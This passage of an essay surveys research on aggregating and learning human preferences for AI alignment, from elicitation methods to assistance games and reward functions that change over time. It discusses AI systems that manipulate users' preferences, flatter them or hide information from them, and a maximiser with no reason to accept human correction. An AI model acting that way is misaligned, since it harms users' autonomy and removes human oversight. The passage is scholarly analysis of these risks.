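Gölz and colleagues' bound for single comparisons is a reason to ask each person more than once. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the form of people's utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed in the population. A developer could then pursue aims other than maximising average utility, such as favouring responses that leave nobody badly off. One comparison per person isn't enough for such aims, because a population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same even split as one divided into equal halves with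 strongly opposed preferences.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, place no conditions on how different people's utilities are related. Instead, they ask each person to compare the same pair d times. If p is the probability that a person picks x, the Boltzmann rule implies

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) × Σ_k [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k

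where k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. The term p^k is the probability that x wins the first k comparisons in a row, so we can estimate it by counting how often that happens, without knowing p for anybody. Averaging over people then gives the average difference in utility, apart from an error due to stopping the series at d.

That error shrinks exponentially, so if Δ is the smallest gap between the average utilities of two options, the number of repeats needed to rank the options correctly grows only as log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. Estimating each person's utilities within the allowed range and averaging them instead can need a number of repeats that grows as 1/Δ². A randomised version of the series method usually stops early and compensates by giving later terms more weight when it reaches them. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24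 comparisons per person on average.

The maximum can still be high. In the example with x and y, the minority picks y 99% of the time, and the series converges so slowly for them that the estimate favours x until d reaches about 50. Few people would answer the same question 50 times, and Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data contained fewer than three votes per user. The method also requires each repeated answer to be an independent draw from the Boltzmann rule. Someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it will look completely certain, even if they care very little about the choice.

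Aiyer and Shao also assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same known β. As with Felix and Grace's heating, no number of repeated choices can show whether everyone has the same β.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to answer to estimate the missing information. In its model, a person accumulates evidence until the evidence reaches a boundary, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick choice. The model assumes the same boundary for everyone, which is equivalent to a common β, so a cautious person who waits for more evidence would seem to care less than she does.

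### Asking how much

The methods so far infer how strong a preference is from choices or their timing. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choice frequencies are a poor guide to strength, even for one person. Almost everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore treat the two improvements as equally important.

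There is a proof that no method can always find the best language model if it uses only information about which response is better. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a prompt about style. A person who cares mostly about medicine and a person who cares mostly about style could give identical answers on each prompt but want different models.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and the labellers reported that each took only 6–10% longer than a simple choice. The training method fits rewards so that the difference between two responses' rewards matches the amount the labeller stated.

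In one test, labellers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a simulation with a known reward function, it achieved a 50% higher average reward. With real judgments, the trained model produced the preferred response about as often as before (51.6% against 51.1%), but the figure rose from 52.8% to 56.7% when cases were weighted by the stated amount. On matters of style, it fell from 66.7% to 55.6%. So the amounts mostly changed which cases the model got right, as intended.

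The common unit here is money, and the argument depends on each extra dollar being worth the same to a person. Nobody actually paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which amounts to the equal-variance rule that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend. The division stops rich or extravagant labellers from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how much the labellers care overall. Whitfill and Slocum say they want to learn a single preference, the developer's, rather than add up different people's, so for them the division calibrates measurements. A utilitarian who used the same data to measure the labellers' own welfare would have to defend the division as a way to compare people.

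### Fitting each person and then adding

With enough choices from each person, a developer can follow Oesterheld's order and infer individual utility functions before adding them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. They describe a language model by its "impact", or how far it shifts the average of each feature compared with choosing responses by coin toss. If a model raises brevity by 0.2 and lowers warmth by 0.1, and a user gives brevity a weight of 3 and warmth a weight of 1, her welfare is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

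Total welfare is then a weighted sum of impacts too, and the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. The best model corresponds to the point of this shape furthest in the direction of people's average weights, and finding it is a standard optimisation problem. The designer can also add a floor, such as a rule that nobody may end up worse off than under coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

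They also say that if the training questions resemble the ones the model will be given, RLHF's fitted reward model has the same average impact as picking a random person for each question and letting that person choose. In the example, this means choosing x 59% of the time, whereas adding up utilities means always choosing y.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The language model data covered 2,387 people and 15 features. In that data, RLHF, the utilitarian optimum and a rule that lets a random person decide each left some people worse off than coin tosses would. A floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because satisfying a few people's wishes made everyone else worse off.

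In theory, the random-person rule can lose almost all achievable welfare when a small group cares intensely about something and the majority weakly prefers the opposite, but it lost only a limited share in all four datasets. The population that Gölz and colleagues use in their lower bound has the same structure, so their worst cases may also be uncommon in practice. But Wojtowicz and colleagues infer the size of each person's weights from how consistently that person chose, so they would miss a minority that cared a great deal but chose erratically. Their method sets the scale of each person's utility using this fit and a further weight that the designer chooses for each person. They acknowledge that setting these weights gives the designer power, and add that RLHF already weights people implicitly through who labels the data.

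### Weighing outcomes for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole process for a public policy. They asked people to compare the results of two allocation systems rather than two patients. One system might give recipients 9.7 extra years of life per donor heart and keep 53.5% of waiting patients alive for a year, while the other achieves 10.4 years and 67.4% but gives fewer transplants to poor patients. They based each new question on the previous answers, so they needed only about 40 comparisons per person to determine the weights that 26 respondents from academic communities placed on six objectives.

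On average, the respondents gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, 0.12 to the overall transplant rate, 0.10 to transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 to transplants for economically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 to short transport distances. The weights correctly predicted 76% of the respondents' answers to ten further questions. Language models that read the respondents' written explanations did not predict these answers any better.

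Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average utility function and simulated it on US data from April to December 2019. The trained policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the finer details of what people wanted.

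To put the respondents on one scale, Zilberstein and colleagues rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 and made each person's weights add up to 1. An outcome that is best on every objective therefore scores 1 for everyone, and one that is worst on every objective scores 0. This method, called range scaling, is easier to defend here than in most cases because the model assumes everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst.

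Making each person's weights add up to 1 is still a choice. The elicitation algorithm also uses a version in which the squares of the weights add up to 1. The two versions are interchangeable for a single person, but they can give different results when averaged across people. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life and another cares equally about years of life and waiting-list survival. If each person's weights add up to 1, years of life gets 75% of the total average weight. If the squares add up to 1 instead, it gets 71%.

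## Acting on inferred preferences that can change

Zilberstein and colleagues could fix their respondents' weights before looking for the best transplant policy, because no policy they tried could change those weights. But a machine that works among people for years keeps learning what they want while it acts, and its actions can change what they want.

### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Daniel Dewey proposed the basic scheme in 2011. He worried about machines that maximise a fixed reward. In an example from the LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning*, a machine rewarded for human happiness could alter people's minds until anything made them happy. Dewey instead gave the machine "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, which depends on everything the machine has observed and done. If z is such a record, the machine chooses the action a with the highest value of

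Σ_z P(z | a) × Σ_u P(u | z) × u(z)

*Value learners and wireheading* explains that the machine judges each possible future by the utility functions that would be probable if that future came about. Its example is a drone that can take your sandwich to your workplace or your home. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 70% chance that you want the sandwich at work and a 30% chance that you want it at home. Deliveries to your home always succeed, but the receptionist at work turns away one drone in four. A sandwich delivered where you want it is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Flying straight to work has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and flying straight home has an expected value of 0.3. If the drone first messages you to ask where you want it and you answer truthfully, the expected value rises to 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825.

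The drone could also send a leading message, such as "Home as usual?", to which everybody says yes. If its rule for P(u | z) treats every yes as sincere, this message is worth 1, because it makes the drone certain of the easier goal. If the rule accounts for everybody saying yes, the answer provides no evidence and the value returns to 0.525. When the goal is a fact that the machine can't change, a correct Bayesian posterior averaged over the possible answers always equals the prior, so no question can raise the expected probability of the easier goal.

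*Reward function learning* makes the same contrast between looking up what is right on a read-only list and learning it through a process the learner can influence. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when a machine has a reason to steer its own learning, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has none. We could make the drone indifferent by subtracting 0.25 from the score whenever the answer is "home", so that both answers are worth 0.75. This may be a good way to build a drone, but it wouldn't work as a measure of welfare, because people who want their sandwich at home do get better service.

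In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modeled the learning problem as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The person therefore has a reason to teach the machine what she wants, even if that means acting less efficiently than she would alone, and the machine has a reason to ask her about it.

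For example, a household robot finds a box of old letters in Helen's cupboard. It estimates a 75% chance that she would like the space, in which case throwing the box out is worth 8, and a 25% chance that she treasures the letters, in which case throwing it out is worth −12. Leaving the box alone is worth 0, and interrupting Helen subtracts 1 from the total.

- Throwing the box out is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12 = 3.
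- Asking, and then doing what she says, is worth 0.75 × 8 − 1 = 5.

So the robot asks, even though its best guess is that the box should go. It would act without asking if it were more than about 92% sure that Helen wants the space. The same arithmetic applies if the robot instead announces its plan and waits to see whether she switches it off, as long as waiting also reduces utility by 1.

Whether the robot asks Helen depends on its model of her as well as its uncertainty. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 5 − 9e, so a robot that expects her to be wrong more than 22% of the time will throw the box out without asking.

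### Ignorance that no question can remove

Dewey's inner sum has the same form as Oesterheld's welfare formula. But Dewey's machine and Helen's robot have a posterior because they are uncertain about something, and evidence can reduce that uncertainty. For Oesterheld, the weighted sum is the welfare itself, and there is no actual utility for it to estimate.

If he is right, and a complete description of Helen's brain gives the two goals weights of 75% and 25%, throwing out the letters is simply worth 3 to her. A robot without that description should still ask her, because her answer is evidence about which brain she has. Once the robot knows every cell, asking gives it no new information. Her answer may still matter, because thinking about the letters changes her. She then becomes a new structure with new weights, while the earlier Helen keeps her old ones.

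This weakens the main safety argument for assistance games. Helen's robot lets her overrule it because she has information it lacks. A machine that maximised Oesterheld's total with full physical knowledge would not have this reason to let anyone overrule it.

### Two ways to raise the total

Oesterheld sums the welfare of "all agents ever coming into existence", so the history h affects his total in two ways. It determines the value of u(h) for each utility function u, and it determines which structures exist and therefore which utility functions have weight.

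In the four-structure example, structure B has a welfare of 0.102 in the history h1, which satisfies the goal u1. Switching to h2, which satisfies u2, would raise B's welfare to 0.475, a gain of 0.373. If we could instead stay in h1 and rearrange B into A, welfare at that place would rise to 0.592, a gain of 0.490. A maximiser would therefore change B's preferences instead of satisfying them.

Zinke argues that preference utilitarians should sometimes welcome changing people's preferences. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents may do best to encourage her interest in painting or introduce her to punk. But Zinke also imagines a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes everyone's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine would make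 everyone strongly prefer that it had died on a Tuesday. In a milder example from Derek Parfit, somebody gets you addicted to a drug and gives you a lifetime's supply, so you wake up every morning with a strong desire that you can satisfy at once.

One could object that people also want others to leave their preferences alone. Zinke replies that the machine can change this higher-order preference first, and then the preference it protects. This reply is weaker against Oesterheld's formula, in which a preference counts at every time step when it exists and concerns the whole history, so deleting it later doesn't remove the earlier frustration.

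Suppose the teenager has wanted to be a pop star since she was 15, and would go on wanting it until she dies at 80. For simplicity, each year's version of her has a welfare of 1 if she gets what she wants and 0 if she doesn't. Making her a star gives a total of 65. Turning her into a contented painter at 20 gives 60, since only the five earlier years go unsatisfied, and doing nothing gives 0. So the formula gives some priority to the wants people already have, but the difference is only five units here, and it disappears if someone shapes her wants from birth.

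Zinke considers a stronger rule: satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only if they can't be satisfied. The natural defence of this rule appeals to autonomy, or to people forming their own preferences. Zinke doubts that a pure preference utilitarian can use this defence, because the theory counts only preference satisfaction.

A maximiser could also create new beings whose wants are satisfied. niplav imagines selecting embryos for a strong desire to have been born, and notes that the resulting people might not enjoy their lives much. The being that most wants to exist could be "an intricate e-coli-sized web of diamond". In Oesterheld's formula, creating a being and changing a being's mind are the same operation, because every patch of cells contains some structure at every step. The maximiser only replaces one structure with another, whether it starts from a person or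 from sand.

If utilities run from 0 to 1 and wanting nothing scores 0, even a miserable new being can't lower the total through its own welfare. A being that got 1% of what it wanted would still add 0.01. We could instead set the zero point so that such a being counts negatively, but we can't infer from behaviour where zero belongs, just as we couldn't infer whether to add 5 to all of Ben's utilities.

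### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that ordinary training objectives reward a machine for changing what people want. They extend the Markov decision process by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the machine does.

In their main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would at first rate seeing them at −100, but they would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing them at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him.

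Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. If the average reward after the switch is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best average without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch once the planning horizon is long enough. Switching may lose some reward, but the loss is limited and the gain keeps accumulating. Oesterheld's sum has no last time step, so any limit on the horizon would have to come from outside the sum.

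His formula does count how Bob's earlier selves judge his later years. Suppose Bob is his original self for 10 years and a conspiracy theorist for 30, and the Bob of each year scores every conspiracy-theorist year by his own standards, at −100 before the conversion and 100 after it. The earlier Bobs contribute 10 × 30 × (−100) = −30,000 and the later ones 30 × 30 × 100 = 90,000, so converting him still raises the total. If the system reaches him after 25 years, when he has 15 left, the contributions are −37,500 and 22,500, and it should leave him alone. With these numbers, converting someone raises the total if they have more years ahead of them than behind them.

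Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what the system would do under each one if Bob starts as his original self. The system plans for more than two steps, except where the objective limits it to one step ahead.

| Objective | Which of Bob's preferences count | Effect on Bob | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at each step | Converts him | Rewards changing people |
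| Final | Those he has at the end | Converts him | Ignores all his earlier selves |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in bad preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for helping him improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | His current ones, but the system may not alter their natural development | Leaves him alone | May allow almost no action |
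| Myopic | His current ones, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | The designer has to choose |
| Unambiguous improvement | All he could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Inaction may be the only option |

Training language models on people's choices between finished answers resembles the final objective, since people judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why such models flatter people or hide information from them. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent such problems, because clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust only later. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

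The last objective would be even more restrictive with Oesterheld's full set of utility functions, because any improvement under one function is a loss under its opposite.

### Counting only the wants that exist now

The simplest way to stop a maximiser from creating convenient wants is to have it count only the wants that exist today. It then gains nothing by creating new ones, unless somebody already wants them to exist.

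This corresponds to the initial objective, and its main drawback is that people can't change their minds. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the list is fixed, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them. niplav adds that having any stable preference implies wanting to keep it, so satisfying present preferences means preserving them. niplav doesn't expect this to matter much for people, whose preferences probably aren't consistent enough, but would still like them to be free to reflect on their values and grow.

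Fixing the list still leaves a reason to change people. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that serves his present ambition will turn him into a poet and keep him at it, even though he will rate every later step at −10.

It also gives no say to people who are not yet born. One could add a list for each new generation, but then the machine would have an incentive to influence who is born and what they want.

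A stranger problem arises if one of today's preferences is for more copies of itself. niplav describes a preference P whose only content is that the world should contain as many physical copies of P as possible, and notes that a program can refer to itself in this way. Suppose P exists alongside 1,000 other preferences of equal strength. If we keep updating the list and the copies of P double every year, there will be 1,024 after ten years, enough to outweigh all the others. If we close the list today, P never has more than 1/1,001 of the total weight. Even then, a maximiser would put copies of P in any part of the universe that no other preference concerns.

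### Counting only frustration

The philosopher Christoph Fehige proposed a different remedy, antifrustrationism, in 1998. It holds that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and that only frustrated preferences make the world worse. It implies that we ought to give people what they want, but that creating new people with satisfied preferences does no good.

To apply this to Oesterheld's formula, we can score a satisfied goal 0 instead of 1 and a frustrated one −1 instead of 0, leaving indifference at 0. Structure A then scores −0.056 in h1 and −0.592 in h2. The gap is still 0.536, so the change doesn't affect comparisons between histories that contain the same structures. But the web of diamond whose goal is to exist now adds nothing, so a maximiser has no reason to build it.

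Fehige's proposal removes the reason to make people want what is already the case, but it still favours deleting wants they can't satisfy, which is the other half of what Zinke's machine does. For the would-be pop star, doing nothing now scores −65 and making her a star scores 0. Turning her into a contented painter at 20 and leaving her with no ambitions both score −5, though many people would think the painter better off.

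The more serious problem with antifrustrationism is that it can imply nobody should exist. A person who gets everything she ever wants scores 0, the same as if she had never been born, and anyone with an unfulfilled wish scores less. The best future therefore has nobody in it, unless people's existence satisfies enough of other people's wants. Fehige's supporters can consistently reply that an empty world contains nobody who misses out. Existing people's wish to have descendants would also count against emptying the world, but then the case for future people depends entirely on whether existing people want them.

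### Wants as they would have been

A third response is to let people's preferences change, but only count the changes that would have happened without the machine. Carroll and colleagues write this "natural shifts" objective as

E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

where θ is the state of mind that determines the person's reward function R_θ. The machine's own actions affect what happens, but not the weights on the reward functions that judge it. Bob's system therefore has nothing to gain by converting him, and if he would have come to like conspiracy theories anyway, it can take that into account.

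However, the objective gives no credit for improving anyone's preferences. If a tutoring program gives a girl a love of mathematics she would never otherwise have had, the objective evaluates the rest of her life using the preferences of someone who doesn't care for mathematics. It also doesn't protect Derek, who would naturally have gone on wanting to be a poet.

The word "natural" may also make the baseline sound better than it is. Without the machine, Bob would still have met advertisers, neighbours and politicians, some of whom would have tried to change his mind for their own purposes. As these systems become part of ordinary life, it also gets harder to say what someone would have wanted without them. In Oesterheld's deterministic worlds, removing the machine means either breaking the rule d or changing the past, the same choice that divided causal and evidential decision theorists.

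Carroll and colleagues point out that we sometimes can't tell good influence from bad using the formal model alone. Suppose instead that Bob hates exercise, a trainer persuades him to take it up, and he comes to love it. His first session scores −100 and the later ones +100, as with the conspiracy theories. A rule that uses only those numbers has to treat both cases alike, even though most people would approve of the trainer.

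### How much do people's answers change?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured how stable people's moral preferences are over a couple of weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight features of each patient, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

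Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

When asked to make the same comparison repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. A person's models from two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

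Most of this is compatible with fixed preferences. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a person who always prefers one patient by 2.75 units will choose the other 6% of the time, and at 1.39 units this rises to 20%. The rule also predicts more changes in hard cases. These random slips can make separate models disagree too, since each model is based on only 60 answers. But if slips were the only cause, sessions a week apart should agree as well as consecutive ones. The weak decline in agreement over time is therefore better evidence of real change than the 6–20% rate of changed answers.

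Instability makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both kinds of stability. A neural network trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time in three of four tests.

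Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers a better guide, or working out what they really thought, which would make the later ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need people's reasons. Their participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions over a few weeks, a short time for moral change, so the study provides little evidence about how doctors' views develop over a career.

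A value learner that assumes a fixed utility function can be badly wrong even when a change in preferences is easy to see. If the tea drinker chooses tea for ten mornings and coffee for the next ten, the evidence cancels out and the posterior returns to 50–50, although anyone watching would expect coffee tomorrow. Oesterheld's definition avoids this mistake because it assigns goals to each time step separately. It also avoids having to choose between the earlier and later preferences by counting each for as long as it lasts, but that includes preferences people have only because they are tired.

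### Preferences made from reasons

All these proposals assume that people have preferences, even if those preferences change. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from more basic values, reasons and norms, often at the moment of choosing. For example, a man might refuse to read his daughter's diary because doing so would betray her trust. A number attached to the outcome "diary unread" leaves out that reason, so it gives little guidance about reading her e-mails.

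There is a lot of evidence that people construct preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. If Helen had never thought about the letters, the question may partly create the preference that her robot is trying to discover.

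Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a single utility function can always represent what someone values. Iris can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and she thinks neither life is better. If the two were exactly equal for her, a slightly higher salary would make being a lawyer better, but she finds that it doesn't. No utility function can describe this, because it would have to give both careers the same number, and adding the higher salary would then make the lawyer's number larger.

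Finally, people's answers may express a norm instead of a want. Someone who says that the sicker patient should get the kidney is probably stating how hospitals ought to behave, not what would satisfy her. Adding up such answers would treat a judgement about fairness as a personal interest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. This changes the question from what is best overall to what people could agree on, and a utilitarian will still ask whether the agreement is good.

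The best reply to the argument from construction is that constructed preferences can still be predictable. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a way to make this precise. We can explain many of a person's values as means to more basic ones, given her beliefs, just as we explain her actions as means to things she values. If the father won't read the diary because he values his daughter's trust, we can predict, even if we have never seen him near her computer, that he won't read her e-mails either unless she asks him to.

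This reply suits Oesterheld's approach in one respect, because his evidence is the whole brain, including the father's values, his habits of reasoning and any preference he has already formed. Oesterheld's utility functions also cover complete histories, so they can distinguish a history in which the father keeps his word from one in which he breaks it and nobody finds out, but they leave out the father's reasons.

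The formula has more trouble with Iris. We might give her goals of security and self-expression a weight of 0.5 each. If law scores 0.8 on security and 0.3 on self-expression, and music scores the reverse, both careers have a welfare of 0.55. That seems to represent her conflict fairly. But if a higher salary raises law's security score to 0.81, its welfare rises to 0.555, and the formula recommends law. To respect her judgement that neither life is better, we would have to keep the two goals separate and call one career better only if it does at least as well on both. With millions of people and many goals each, hardly any history would then be better than another.
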